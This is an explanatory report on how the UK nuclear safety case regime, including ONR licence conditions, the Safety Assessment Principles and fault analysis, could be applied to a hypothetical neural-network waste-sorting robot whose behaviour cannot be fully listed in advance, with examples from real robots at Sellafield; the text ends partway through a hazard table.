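# Applying the UK nuclear safety case to autonomous robots whose behaviour cannot be fully listed in advance

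## What the UK nuclear regime requires, and what it assumes about the plant

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an operation is safe within stated limits. In Great Britain the operator of a nuclear site must hold a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which also inspects the site, and must have a safety case for every operation there that may affect safety. The method suits plant whose behaviour engineers can write down before they build it, such as a crane, a ventilation fan or an interlock on a shield door. It suits robots that work partly by machine learning less well, because their makers train them on examples rather than writing down how to tell one object from another, and cannot list in advance everything the robots will do.

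Suppose a site operator wants a robot arm to sort 20,000 items of radioactive waste a year inside a shielded cell, a room whose thick walls and windows protect people outside from radiation. Cameras photograph each item, a neural network classifies it, and the arm places it in one of several containers. The robot and all figures about it are hypothetical. Most of the robot is ordinary machinery that a nuclear engineer would know how to justify. The main difficulty is justifying the network, which is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training data and not from a written design.

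### A licence for an operator and a site

The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* prohibits anyone from using a site without a licence to install or operate a nuclear reactor or any other installation prescribed by regulations. ONR lists the prescribed kinds in its guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026). They include plants that make fuel from enriched uranium or plutonium, plants that process irradiated fuel, and stores for irradiated fuel or bulk quantities of other radioactive matter from the fuel cycle. The licensing rules do not cover fusion plants. A cell for sorting reactor waste would most likely be on an already licensed site, such as Sellafield.

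ONR grants the licence to a named corporate body for a defined site. The licence does not expire, and the holder cannot transfer it. An applicant that belongs to a larger group must show that it, not its parent, will be the "controlling mind" on the site. The licence holder, or licensee, is normally also the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for controlling the risk.

The licensee must justify a robot as equipment under one of the conditions attached to the site licence, because machines are not licensed individually. Licence condition 19 (LC19), on construction and installation, applies if the robot is part of a new plant, and LC22, on modifications, applies if it goes into an existing cell. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) defines "modification" broadly, as any alteration to buildings, plants, operations, processes or safety cases, so transferring control of an existing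 robot arm from a person to a neural network is a modification. Under LC22 the licensee must classify the change by its safety significance, divide it into stages where appropriate, and produce documents that justify it. ONR can require its consent before each new stage, and it can order a halt.

Generic design assessment is the closest the UK regime comes to approving a design. It is an optional review of a reactor design, usually done before anyone applies for a licence. A reactor that passes still needs a safety case for its site, in which the licensee shows that the installation is substantially the same as the assessed design and justifies any differences. ONR describes the process for reactors, and robot vendors have no obvious equivalent.

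ONR expects each licensee to maintain a "design authority", a group inside the organisation that understands the plant's design and approves every change to it. It also expects the licensee to be an "intelligent customer", able to specify, supervise and judge what contractors supply. The licensee can draw on the vendor's expertise but keeps the final responsibility. This is routine for a gearbox but much harder for a trained network, because the vendor may itself know the network mainly through tests and may have no deeper understanding to pass on.

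### The conditions and the general duty

The 1965 Act requires ONR to attach to each licence the conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety. Licensees work under 36 standard conditions, ranging from marking the site boundary (LC2) to having enough money and staff (LC36). LC23 matters most for the robot. For any operation that may affect safety, the licensee must "produce an adequate safety case to demonstrate the safety of that operation" and identify in it the limits and conditions necessary for safety. The licence calls these "operating rules", and the licensee must keep to them at all times. "Operations" include the treatment, keeping and carriage of radioactive waste, so they include sorting it.

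In its August 2026 guide to LC23 for inspectors, ONR distinguishes operating rules from operating instructions. In its example of a plutonium glovebox, the maximum number of cans allowed inside is an operating rule, and the procedure for moving cans in and out is an operating instruction. ONR wants rules that operators can understand and check against something they can measure. "No more than one open container in the cell" would meet this requirement, but "The network must recognise the item correctly" would not, because the operator has no instrument that shows when the network is wrong.

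Several other conditions apply to the robot. The licensee may run it only for commissioning until the relevant commissioning stage is complete and the licensee has considered a safety case that includes the results (LC21). Suitably qualified and experienced people must control and supervise every operation that may affect safety (LC26), which limits how autonomous the robot can be on a licensed site. Suitable safety devices must be connected and working whenever the plant runs (LC27). If ONR is dissatisfied, it can direct the licensee to shut down an operation (LC31).

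The licensee also has the general safety duties of any employer. Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 extends a similar duty to other people whom the employer's work may affect. Regulators usually express this standard as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the dutyholder must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. The 1974 Act supplies much of the standard that the safety case required by LC23 must meet.

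The robot's maker also has duties under section 6 of the 1974 Act. Anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies equipment for use at work must make it safe so far as is reasonably practicable, test it as necessary, and tell the user what use it was designed or tested for. A supplier can be relieved of part of this duty if the buyer undertakes in writing to take specified precautions. There is also an exception for dangers that arise only in circumstances shown to be ones that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. It is unclear how a court would apply that exception to a learned component. A maker can foresee that the network will misread some pieces of waste, even if it cannot foresee which ones, so it would be unwise to rely on a particular error being unforeseeable.

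### Goals in place of rules

Most of this law is goal-setting. Parliament and ONR set the result that must be achieved, and the licensee chooses how to achieve it and justifies that choice. A prescriptive regime also sets the method. For example, a rule might cap the speed of a robot arm, and an inspector would check it. Under type approval, an authority examines one example of a product and then allows the maker to sell identical copies. Neither a speed check nor a type certificate would be enough to show that a robot is safe on a nuclear site, because the danger depends on what surrounds it. An arm that is harmless over a tray of contaminated gloves may be able to breach a container of plutonium in the next cell.

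Goal-setting is attractive for new technology because a licensee can propose a robot that no rule-writer anticipated without waiting for a change in the law. It also creates uncertainty, because no checklist can settle whether the safety case is adequate, and much depends on the judgement of the inspector who reads it. Prescription is often less work for everybody when a product is mature and engineers agree on what makes it safe, but for learned components somebody would first have to work out which rules to write.

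ONR gives its inspectors two layers of guidance. Inspectors assess a safety case against the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs), and the Technical Assessment Guides (TAGs) go into detail on single subjects, such as ALARP or computer-based safety systems. Neither is a design standard, and in most cases the SAPs are not law. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the draft of a new edition, uses "must" only for a handful of fundamental principles that closely follow legal and international obligations, and "should" for nearly everything else. A dutyholder may take another approach if it can show that the approach leads to equivalent safety. A dutyholder using a learned component will almost certainly need that freedom somewhere.

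The 2014 edition of ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, as revised in 2020, governs until ONR issues a new one, and ONR was still referring inspectors to it in August 2026. ONR consulted on a draft of the new edition from 27 July to 18 September 2026, with the final version due in December, according to *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (ONR, 2026). The draft, labelled "Issue 0 (For consultation)", shows what ONR intends, but its wording may change, perhaps in the parts that concern robots, since the consultation document has a separate heading for programmable safety systems (ONR, 2026). ONR and the Environment Agency have also told ministers how they would speed up licensing, according to *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026).

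### Claims, arguments and evidence

ONR describes a safety case as a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is a statement about safety that somebody could dispute, an argument gives the reason to believe it, and the evidence is whatever a reader can go and check. For the example robot, one small piece of the case might run:

- Claim: the arm cannot strike the cell window, which is part of the shielding.
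- Argument: steel stops halt the arm 300 mm short of the window, whatever command the controller sends.
- Evidence: a strength calculation for the stops, a measurement of the gap at installation, and yearly inspection records.

The layout makes it easy to see where the case can be challenged. Here the evidence may be excellent and the argument still wrong, because if the gripper is holding a pipe that sticks out by half a metre, the pipe will reach the glass before the arm reaches the stops. The author of the case has to foresee this. A full case contains hundreds of such pieces, usually in a hierarchy, with the main claims in a head document and the supporting detail beneath it.

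A safety case should be written first for the licensee, whose managers and operators need to know what keeps the plant safe, but cases tend to grow into documents written for the regulator. In June 2026 ONR revised its guidance to restore the safety case to what its deputy director Colin Tait called "a practical tool" (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). ONR also notes in the draft SAPs that producing a case does not by itself make an installation safe, since people still have to take the actions it describes.

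For the network, the claim might be that the robot will never put a battery into the container whose contents go to a press, where a crushed battery could start a fire. With conventional software, the argument would be that the specification defines a battery by certain features and the program checks for each of them, and the evidence would be a code review. A trained network has no such list and no code that corresponds to one. The licensee could offer 10,000 test photographs that the network classified correctly. Those are good evidence for a statistical claim about how often the network errs on items like those in the test, which is weaker than the claim that the robot will never make this mistake.

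### What a conventional case takes for granted

The battery example fails because a conventional safety case rests on assumptions that hold so well for ordinary plant that they rarely need stating. None of the four that matter here is itself a licence condition, but the work ONR expects of a licensee reflects each of them.

One assumption is that a complete specification exists. The licence defines commissioning as the process of making plant operational and verifying that it accords with "design assumptions" and meets its safety criteria. This verification is straightforward if a document gives the right response to each situation. For the sorting robot, the designers can specify the arm's reach, speed and grip, but they cannot fully describe what a battery looks like when it is bent, dirty, half inside a glove and lit from the wrong side. Designers usually choose a learned component because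 they cannot write such a description.

Engineers also assume that they can list the faults. Principle SC.5 of ONR's draft SAPs calls for a "complete" safety case, covering all activities, modes of operation, faults and hazards. Inspectors checking operating rules should likewise confirm that the rules cover all identified sources of hazard and all identified fault sequences. A pump can stop, run too fast, leak or overheat, and an analyst will find these faults by working through its parts. The parts of a neural network are numbers, typically millions of them, and inspecting them one at a time does not reveal that the network mistakes a torn glove for a battery.

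The design should also be traceable. ONR speaks of a "golden thread" from the safety case to the operating rules and on to the instructions that people follow, so that anyone can trace a limit back to the danger that led to it. In conventional software, each requirement can similarly be traced to the lines of code that meet it, but training a network breaks that link. The licensee can and should record the training images and the settings the engineers used, but these records explain how the network was produced, not why it put a particular item in a particular container.

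Finally, the regime assumes that the plant stays as it was when the licensee justified it, apart from deliberate changes and ageing that inspection can track. A licensee can prevent the most alarming breach of this assumption by freezing the network after training, but the waste may still change. If the cell starts receiving waste from another building that is unlike the items used in testing, the network's error rate can rise even though no one has changed the machine.

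How serious this problem is depends on how literally one reads the word "all". If a complete safety case had to consider every fault, neither a learned component nor a reactor could have one. ONR's wording is less strict elsewhere. Under principle FP.4 of the draft, safety assessment should include all *significant* faults and hazards, and the inspectors' guide refers to *identified* ones. Under the draft's principle on uncertainty (SC.7), the licensee should state what it does not know and compensate with caution elsewhere. Where knowledge of a risk is uncertain, inspectors may focus more on the hazard, meaning how bad the consequences could be, than on its likelihood. ONR also prefers a single simple limit that covers several related fault sequences to a separate limit for each one.

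So nuclear engineers already know how to argue for safety without a full list of faults, by bounding the consequences of a whole class of them. The steel stops, for example, hold for every command the controller could send, including commands nobody has imagined, so the author of the case doesn't need to know why the network sent them. It is still unclear how much of a robot's safety can rest on such arguments, and what they cannot cover.

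### Behaviour that nobody can list

Behaviour is *not fully enumerable* when nobody can list every input, the correct response to it and every way of failing. The number of inputs is only part of the problem, but it is very large. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, or roughly 10^24,082. At 20,000 items a year, the robot would see only a million in fifty years.

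A large number of inputs need not be a problem. A temperature trip with a 16-bit sensor has 65,536 possible readings, but one rule can replace a full list of them because cutting the power whenever the reading is above the set point gives the right response in every case. People can usually tell whether a photograph of waste shows a battery, but they cannot write a rule that covers all such photographs, so testers can only check the network against more examples. They also cannot safely assume that a correct answer on one picture means the network will be right about similar ones, because it may give different answers for two pictures that look the same to a person.

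The robot can be entirely deterministic even though nobody can list everything it will do. Once training has finished, its network is a fixed mathematical function, *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the image, *w* is the set of weights produced by training, and *y* is the output. On the same software and hardware, the same image will normally give the same output every time. A relay, by contrast, fails at random times, but the analyst can list the ways it may fail, sticking open or sticking closed, and use records from other relays to estimate how often each will happen.

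Making software deterministic does not make its behaviour possible to list in advance, though people often confuse the two. A vendor may offer to freeze the weights and remove every random element from the software. This lets engineers replay an incident and get the same result, but it doesn't help them list what the robot might do. If a deterministic network misreads a certain crushed battery, it will do so every time.

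The line between systems whose behaviour can be fully listed and those whose behaviour cannot is blurred. A large conventional program also has more states than anybody could test, so its developers rely on the specification and the structure of the code, both of which can be wrong. Operators are an even better example. Nobody can list everything they will do in a control room, yet the regime has accommodated them from the start. The licensee trains them (LC10), gives safety-related duties only to those with suitable qualifications and experience (LC12) and has their work supervised (LC26).

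The robot can be treated in the same way, as a trainee, only to a limited extent. An examiner who watches a person handle ten varied problems sensibly has some reason to trust that person with an eleventh, because people's mistakes are broadly familiar and a confused person often notices and asks for help. Even ten thousand good answers from a network support a much narrower conclusion. LC27 is far easier to apply to the robot, since a steel stop works equally well whether the error comes from a tired operator or a badly trained network.

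## Defining the robot's task, place and authority

Work on a robot's safety case starts by fixing one task in one location. Engineers need to know what the arm will carry, where it will carry it and what stands nearby before they can place protection such as a steel stop between the arm and a container. The licensee must also decide how much the robot may do without human approval, because an operator who approves each movement can catch some errors before they do damage.

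### One task in one place

Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, say that an analysis of a robot's behaviour is "not sufficient" for a safety case if it leaves out the specific task and location. A vendor's general analysis can still give the arm's reach, its greatest force and the distance it travels after a stop command, and those figures carry over from one site to the next. But whether the stopping distance is short enough depends on the site. An arm that travels 150 mm after a stop command will stop short of a container half a metre away but could hit one 50 mm away.

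A robot's strength also has to be judged against its surroundings. One case study at an April 2019 workshop, which six ONR staff attended, was a remote-controlled arm inside a glovebox, a sealed box in which workers normally handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. *Workshop Report* (Luckcuck, 2019) recorded that an operator could accidentally breach the box more easily with the arm than by hand. Engineers had designed such containment with human strength in mind.

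A learned component adds another reason to fix the location. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, states that the operating conditions must cover how often each kind of input occurs as well as the limits on what may occur. Suppose the network in the sorting robot misreads 5% of batteries and 0.1% of everything else. If one item in a hundred is a battery, it will make about 30 errors in a year's 20,000 items. If the site starts sending waste in which one item in ten is a battery, the same network will make about 118. A list of permitted items would not reveal this change, because the kinds of item are the same.

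Fixing the task also makes it possible to list some of the robot's behaviour, because its actions are far easier to limit than the images it receives. The National Nuclear Laboratory brought a laser-cutting arm to the 2019 workshop. The operator chose the start and end of a cut and the system planned the path between them, but the laser would fire only while it pointed at a reinforced backplate. Like the steel stops, this limit held whatever path the system planned.

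A safety case written for one cell does not transfer to another. Operators would like it to, since they buy robots partly to move them around. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report that regulators and engineers at a 2024 workshop saw particular difficulty in giving robots tasks beyond their original safety limits. They suggest reusing the argument's structure as a template. That would save drafting time, but somebody would still have to identify the hazards of each new place.

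### What the description must contain

In the example cell, waste arrives on a tray. A learned vision model chooses the next item, classifies it, and gives the points where the gripper should close and where the arm should set the item down. A fixed table links each class to a container, and conventional software moves the arm between the points. Sealed cans of dusty waste are kept in the same cell until collection.

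The concern is that a hazardous movement could break a container and release radioactive material into the cell and perhaps beyond it. A vision error could cause such a movement in several ways. The network might mistake the lid of a sealed can for a loose item and make the gripper close on it. It might give a set-down point that is already occupied, so that the arm drives a heavy valve into a full container. Or it might detect only half of a long pipe, and the undetected end would sweep across the cans as the arm turned. In each case, the motors, the gripper and the conventional software would all be working as designed.

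The licensee needs a written description of the robot's task, place and authority that is precise enough for someone to notice when the robot is operating outside it. For the sorting robot, the description might contain these entries.

| Subject | Entry for the sorting robot |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | One named cell with fixed lighting; dry waste from one named building; items up to 5 kg and 600 mm long; the expected share of each kind of item |
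| People nearby | Nobody in the cell while the arm has power; operators outside the shielding; maintenance staff enter only after the cans have gone |
| Materials | Contaminated metal, plastic and gloves, with occasional batteries; sealed cans of dust; no liquids or gas cylinders |
| Permitted actions | Lift one item from the tray, carry it along an approved route and lower it into one of four containers, opened one at a time; no cutting, stacking or opening of cans |
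| Safe state | Arm stationary, gripper still closed on whatever it holds |
| Operator's role | Watches by camera, can stop the arm at any time, and moves by remote control any item the robot rejects |

Adelard points out that the safe state depends on the application. Cutting the power is sensible for many machines, but if the gripper opens when it loses power, an emergency stop will drop a can. The designers would therefore want springs or a mechanical lock to keep the gripper shut. Even then, the arm may stop with a leaking item in mid-air, and the operator needs a way to put it down.

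Each entry is also an assumption that may turn out false. The 2024 workshop discussed a small wheeled robot for photographing a room containing radioactive material. Its designers assumed that they would receive a detailed map of the inspection points, that the charging station would be outside the room, and that radiation levels would stay stable once the robot was inside. The charging station's location is easy to check, but stable radiation is harder to guarantee, and the licensee would have to keep measuring it. In the sorting cell, the least reliable entry is "no liquids or gas cylinders", because it depends on people in another building having packed the waste correctly, possibly decades ago.

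### How much the robot may decide

Adelard distinguishes four levels of autonomy in its characterisation report and rates the risk of each in a companion report, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026).

| Level | What the system does | What the operator does | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Provides information | Interprets it and decides | Low |
| Advice | Suggests an action | Reviews each suggestion and must accept it before anything happens | Low |
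| Limited control | Makes simple decisions and takes actions of limited scope, such as moving one actuator | Oversees, and can intervene or veto | Medium |
| Full autonomy | Plans complex sequences of actions affecting several interdependent systems | Probably little oversight | High |

These ratings compare the levels with one another and leave out how bad the worst accident would be. Adelard itself cautions that a purely advisory system could pose a high risk if it misled operators about a critical operation.

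The sorting robot falls between limited control and full autonomy. It carries out a sequence of actions (choose, grip, carry, release), using more than one actuator to move its joints. But it affects no other system, and conventional software confines it to approved routes, speeds and forces. Limited control is a fair label as long as those limits lie outside the network. If the vendor let the network plan its own routes, the label would have to change, even though the robot would look the same to an observer.

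Adelard's other table includes consequence and detectability, and rates the risk by how a failure of the learned component would affect safety functions.

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

"Detectable" here means that a conventional monitor, or a person watching, would probably notice the failure when it happened or soon afterwards. "Undetectable" failures include answers that are plausible but wrong. Putting a battery in the wrong container is one, since the arm moves smoothly and nothing looks wrong. The lower rating seems too lenient for a crushed can. It would get that rating on a literal reading because it is easy to detect, but the dust has already escaped by the time the operator sees the can give way. For hazardous movements, a licensee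 would do better to count a failure as detectable only if something can detect it and stop the arm before contact.

The table omits the frequency of failure because Adelard thinks it may be very hard to estimate, especially for inputs unlike the training data. So the ratings can guide how much evidence to demand, but they cannot show that a risk is tolerable. Adelard also advises against using discrete levels to grade how hard a system is to justify, because the difficulty depends so much on the kind of model. It recommends that ONR and industry try their methods on systems up to limited control before attempting full autonomy.

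*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), had earlier proposed a coarser scheme. It has four categories, based on whether a failure could significantly affect safety or security and whether the AI assists human decisions or acts largely by itself. Software that helps engineers design a safety system can do great harm if it is wrong, but the engineers have time to check its output before using it. An AI that controls a protection system can do as much harm, and there is no time to check its output, so either it must work properly or something more robust must limit the damage.

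The regulators draw their dividing line according to the time available for checking. For a robot arm, this is a more practical test than a label such as "limited control", because an operator who could in principle veto a movement may have half a second to do it. Adelard's scheme also covers failures that nobody would notice however long they had. Adelard designed it so that ONR could map systems onto the four boxes. Neither scheme is binding, since the three regulators state that their paper is not guidance and Adelard's reports are a contractor's proposals.

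The sorting robot is clearly on the side of the four-box model for systems that act by themselves. Whether its failures are significant depends on what is in the cans, and a licensee could move the robot into the less demanding box by removing the cans from the cell before the arm starts. This may well be cheaper than improving the network. The shielded cell also helps. Adelard expects full autonomy to remain limited to uses with no safety significance, or to those where external constraints bound what the system can do, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

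### A hypothetical case for a robot in a storage pond

Anderson and Dennis worked through most of these steps for an imaginary robot boat that surveys a storage pond, where spent fuel lies under more than 10 m of water. The boat is loosely based on a real vessel and navigates with a learned image classifier. ONR and Sellafield Ltd commented on the draft safety case.

Their main claim is that the robot is adequately safe for its task. They support it with the study that compared options, the hazard analysis, the safety requirements drawn from that analysis, the design's compliance with those requirements and with accepted standards, and the management system in which people use the robot. The boat could splash contaminated water, break down where nobody can retrieve it, or ignite hydrogen at the surface. They examine in detail a collision with the pond or its contents. Based on experience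 of such ponds, they estimate that a collision would result in a radiation dose below 2 millisieverts (mSv), and say that a real licensee would use its own site's experience.

They argue that a robot's designers can mostly provide an "occurrence barrier", which stops the unwanted event from happening, while barriers that limit the harm afterwards usually lie outside the robot. They offer two ways of building an occurrence barrier.

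Method 1 is a ring of whiskers around the hull. When a whisker touches something, it trips a microswitch, which opens a relay and cuts power to the propellers. Engineers can estimate how often such a simple device will fail, and the argument barely relies on the classifier. It still depends on a minimal claim that the boat will mostly avoid obstacles by itself. Otherwise the whiskers would trip constantly and wear out, or an irritated operator might disable them. The drawback is that the whiskers can only stop the boat, even when it might have steered away instead.

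Method 2 would let the boat steer away from obstacles. An ultrasonic or laser sensor would work alongside the classifier to detect them, and a warning from either would trigger avoidance. A program made of explicit rules would then choose the manoeuvre. Each rule specifies when it applies and what it does, so software called a model checker can explore the combinations and test whether the program ever breaks a stated requirement. A timer would stop the boat if avoidance took too long. The authors were reasonably certain that Method 1 would work at once, but thought Method 2 was not yet feasible because the checking tools were academic software that relied on Java, not on a real-time system built for safety.

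They conclude that autonomy is not necessarily a barrier to using robots on UK nuclear sites. The case supports this for robots that a simple device can stop safely. It is weaker evidence that a licensee could complete such a case, because several parts are placeholders for documents that an imaginary robot cannot have, and because they assume that a study of the options has already found an autonomous robot necessary. They considered it infeasible to rest a safety claim on the learned classifier, and neither method does so. They acknowledge that a gap remains where the licensee wants the autonomy itself to provide the safety.

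The sorting arm would be harder to protect with whiskers. A boat drifts slowly on flat water when its propellers stop, but a loaded arm has momentum and carries objects that stick out beyond any whisker fixed to it. The arm also has to touch things to do its job, so contact alone cannot be the signal to stop.

### Robots now on UK nuclear sites

Sites already use robots for similar work, but people or fixed programs make most of the decisions. At Sellafield, a robot arm routinely runs pre-programmed tasks, including swabbing the outside of a container for contamination and dropping the swab in a box (World Nuclear News, *Simulator aids upgrade of Sellafield robots*). People also operate remote-handling robots in hot cells and gloveboxes, and *RAICo software speeds nuclear robot training setup* (Mitchell, 2026) describes new simulator software for training.

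The best-known robot at Sellafield is Spot, a four-legged machine that inspects, scans and measures radiation. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* describes a three-day trial in 2021, a first deployment in a highly radioactive area in 2023/24, and a move from trials to routine use. In March 2025 Sellafield Ltd reported that operators at a science park in Whitehaven had controlled a Spot at Sellafield. The company's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* describes an early 2026 trial of a swabbing tool mounted on a four-legged robot, in an area containing radioactive material. The company emphasises remote operation and does not explain how much of a route Spot follows by itself.

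CARMA II makes more of its own decisions. This wheeled robot maps contamination on floors. Largue (2025), in *Robot completes radioactivity detection tests at UK's Sellafield*, calls it autonomous and reports multiple deployments on the site. But it only collects data, which health physics staff then interpret. If it misses a patch of floor, the map may be misleading, which is serious, but the robot does not grip anything that could break.

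The closest real counterpart to the example robot is Auto-SAS, a system for sorting radioactive waste at the former Oldbury power station in Gloucestershire. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *NDA launches pioneering robotics partnership to manage nuclear waste* puts the investment at up to £9.5 million over four years. Sensors will categorise each item, and robotic manipulators will then grasp it and send it down the appropriate waste route, separating low-level from intermediate-level waste. The system has not yet handled real waste. The developers have until August 2027 to deliver a working version in an environment without radioactive material, and a demonstration at Oldbury will follow. The tender notice requires a factory acceptance test and compliance with the site operator's process for justifying safety and design before the equipment moves to the site (Contracts Finder, 2024).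 A separate contract to design and build the Oldbury facility runs to September 2027 (Contracts Finder, 2026).

The robots that handle radioactive objects on these sites mostly follow a program or a human operator, and the robot with the most freedom to move does not handle anything. Auto-SAS would combine handling with freedom of movement. Current practice fits Adelard's judgement in March 2026 that the industry was still early in the first of three phases, which is for identifying gaps. Adelard places the first acceptance of learned components, in low-integrity uses, in the second phase.

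### Whether a simpler machine would do

The licensee should ask whether the task needs a network before defending its use. The three regulators recommend keeping technology as simple as possible so that engineers can analyse how it fails, and they accept that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system.

A fixed program suits the swabbing arm because its task can be set out in advance. With mixed waste, nobody knows what will lie on the tray or at what angle, so a fixed program would not be enough on its own, though it could still do much of the work. *From Waste Chaos to Compliance* (Tanimola, 2025) presents a nuclear waste sorter that identifies each item and then follows a decision tree based on waste acceptance criteria. The example robot is divided in the same way, so its learned part only recognises the item and locates points in space.

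Remote control is a stronger alternative to the autonomous arm. Handling 20,000 items a year means 80 a day over 250 working days. If an operator with a joystick needs five minutes for each, the day's work takes six hours and forty minutes, which is one person's shift. Remote control would also keep people just as far from the radiation.

This matters because supporters of autonomous sorting usually compare it with sorting by hand, which is obviously more dangerous. The NDA says manual segregation is so hazardous that sites now put mixed waste into the more expensive categories without separating it. It hopes robots will save hundreds of millions of pounds while keeping people out of danger. The regulators' paper makes a similar comparison for gloveboxes, suggesting that the risk of an AI damaging the containment may be negligible compared with the dose it spares the operators. But a remote-controlled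 arm would spare them the same dose. Autonomy mainly adds speed, consistency and the ability to work through the night, and the licensee will have to show what these are worth when it compares the options under ALARP.

In an intermediate version, the network could propose each item, grip and container, and the arm could wait for an operator to accept. Eighty approvals a day, at fifteen seconds each, would take twenty minutes. In Adelard's terms, the robot would drop from limited control to advice. However, people who have watched a system succeed on easy items tend to trust it too readily on hard ones. A licensee that wants the arm to move without approval should be able to say what benefit it would lose by requiring approval.

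## Finding hazards when the behaviour cannot be listed

Once the licensee has decided what the robot may do, its engineers have to work out how that could hurt someone. Nuclear engineers normally start by listing the causes, meaning anything that could go wrong. They then follow each one forward to the harm it could lead to, and show that something stops it first. This works well for a crane, but it fails at the first step for the sorting robot, because nobody can list all the mistakes its network could make.

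### Fault analysis for ordinary plant

An initiating event is a fault or hazard that starts a sequence which could end in harm, such as a snapped crane rope, a driver's mistake or an earthquake. ONR expects the licensee to identify these events systematically and for every operating state. Under the draft SAPs, the list can leave out events that could not give anyone on the site a dose of 0.5 mSv or anyone outside it 0.1 mSv. (The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year from all sources.)

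The engineers then decide which events need design basis analysis, the part of fault analysis that shows the plant can tolerate a fault. The answer depends on how often the event is likely to happen and how large the dose would be if no safety measure worked. ONR sets these thresholds:

| Frequency of the initiating event | Dose on site | Dose off site |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
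| Once in 1,000 to once in 10,000 years | 200 mSv | 10 mSv |
| Once in 10,000 to once in 100,000 years | 500 mSv | 100 mSv |

An event that could exceed either dose set for its frequency needs the full analysis. Faults rarer than about once in 100,000 years do not need it, though the licensee must still show by other means that the risk is ALARP.

Design basis analysis is deliberately pessimistic. The engineers assume that the plant starts in the worst state its operating rules allow, with the worst permitted combination of equipment out for maintenance, and that the worst single failure then occurs somewhere in the safety measures. They cannot count on help from equipment that is not a safety measure. Suppose the sorting arm and its heaviest load have a moving mass of 45 kg, and ordinary software limits the arm to 0.25 m/s. In a collision at that speed, it would deliver ½*mv*², or 1.4 joules.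 But if the software is not a safety measure, the engineers must ignore it and use the highest speed the motors can reach. If that is 2 m/s, the energy is 90 joules.

They also check for cliff edges, where a small change in an assumption causes a large rise in harm. If a sealed can of dust withstands a blow of 50 joules, an arm that hits it at 1.4 m/s (44 joules) releases nothing, but one that hits it at 1.5 m/s (51 joules) may release all the dust. A safety case that relied on a top speed of 1.4 m/s would be weak even if all its calculations were right.

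The engineers summarise the results in a fault schedule, a table that lists each initiating event with its frequency, its possible consequences, the safety measures, how often harm would still occur with those measures in place, and an overall claim about the protection. Events that the same measures protect against can share a row if the engineers add their frequencies. The licensee should not split one event into several rarer ones to escape a requirement.

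Two further analyses apply to more complex or dangerous plant. Probabilistic safety analysis uses realistic estimates rather than pessimistic ones and combines the accident sequences, so it can show that one kind of accident accounts for, say, a tenth of the total risk. Severe accident analysis covers cases where the safety measures fail or the earlier analysis was wrong or incomplete. ONR considers it worthwhile for the highest hazards, such as reactors and spent fuel stores. A sorting cell would probably need little of it.

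### Why the list of failures stays incomplete

Adelard's characterisation report explains why the first step fails for a learned component. Engineers justify a conventional system by showing that it always does the correct thing or fails safely. For that they need a specification that gives the correct behaviour for every input and sequence of inputs. People tend to use AI where no such specification exists, either because the answer is a matter of judgement, as in recognising objects, or because nobody knows exactly what the best answer is, as in complex optimisation. If a definite procedure gave the right answer in every case, a programmer could probably implement it without AI. Because a failure is a departure from correct behaviour, and the specification of correct behaviour is incomplete, the list of failures must be incomplete too.

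In practice, the developers have a broad requirement, such as "identify the batteries", and a set of labelled training images that serves as the detailed specification. The images may not match the requirement. If every battery in them is clean, the network has in effect learned to find clean batteries, and people might not notice until a dirty one arrives.

Adelard says only that the task could "likely" be done without AI, and there are exceptions. Engineers sometimes train a network to imitate a slow calculation because the network is faster, and the calculation then supplies the right answer for every input. The sorting robot's vision model has no such calculation to supply the right answers.

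Correcting errors as they appear will not complete the list either. Retraining a network to fix one error can change its response to every other image, so it may well introduce new errors. Adelard considers it effectively impossible to eliminate all errors.

The later steps of fault analysis are also hard to apply. A frozen network repeats its errors, but since nobody can say which images cause them, Adelard thinks it more practical to treat the errors as random. Engineers can then use statistics, but they still cannot use a fault tree, which traces a system failure back to failures of individual parts and combines their rates, because they cannot trace a network's error to a part. The single-failure assumption is awkward too. One misread photograph can give the sorting robot the wrong class, grip point and set-down point at the same time, so three apparently separate faults may have one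 cause.

Cliff edges are a particular difficulty because a slight change in an image can completely change the network's answer. Engineers can measure how hard a blow it takes to break a can, but they have no comparable way to find every cliff edge in a network.

However, analysts can know that some behaviour is dangerous without knowing the correct behaviour. Nobody can specify where best to grip every piece of scrap, but analysts can easily specify that the arm must not hit a can with more than 50 joules. Adelard's argument establishes that the list of errors is incomplete, but the list of harms may still be nearly complete, and it is much shorter for an arm in a sealed room.

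### Working back from the harm

So the engineers can work in the opposite direction, starting with a list of harms. For each harm, they list the conditions it requires: hazardous material, enough energy or force to release it, and access (the arm can reach the material, and the material can reach a person). They then ask which movements could bring these conditions together, whatever the reason for the movement.

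AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, used this kind of analysis when it considered putting robot arms in gloveboxes. *Robotics Safety Philosophy* (Wallwork and Ross, 2019) estimates the dose from each hazard if nothing prevented or limited it.

| Hazard | Worker at the glovebox | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated wound | 0.1–0.2 mSv | None |
| Direct radiation | Under 1 mSv | None |
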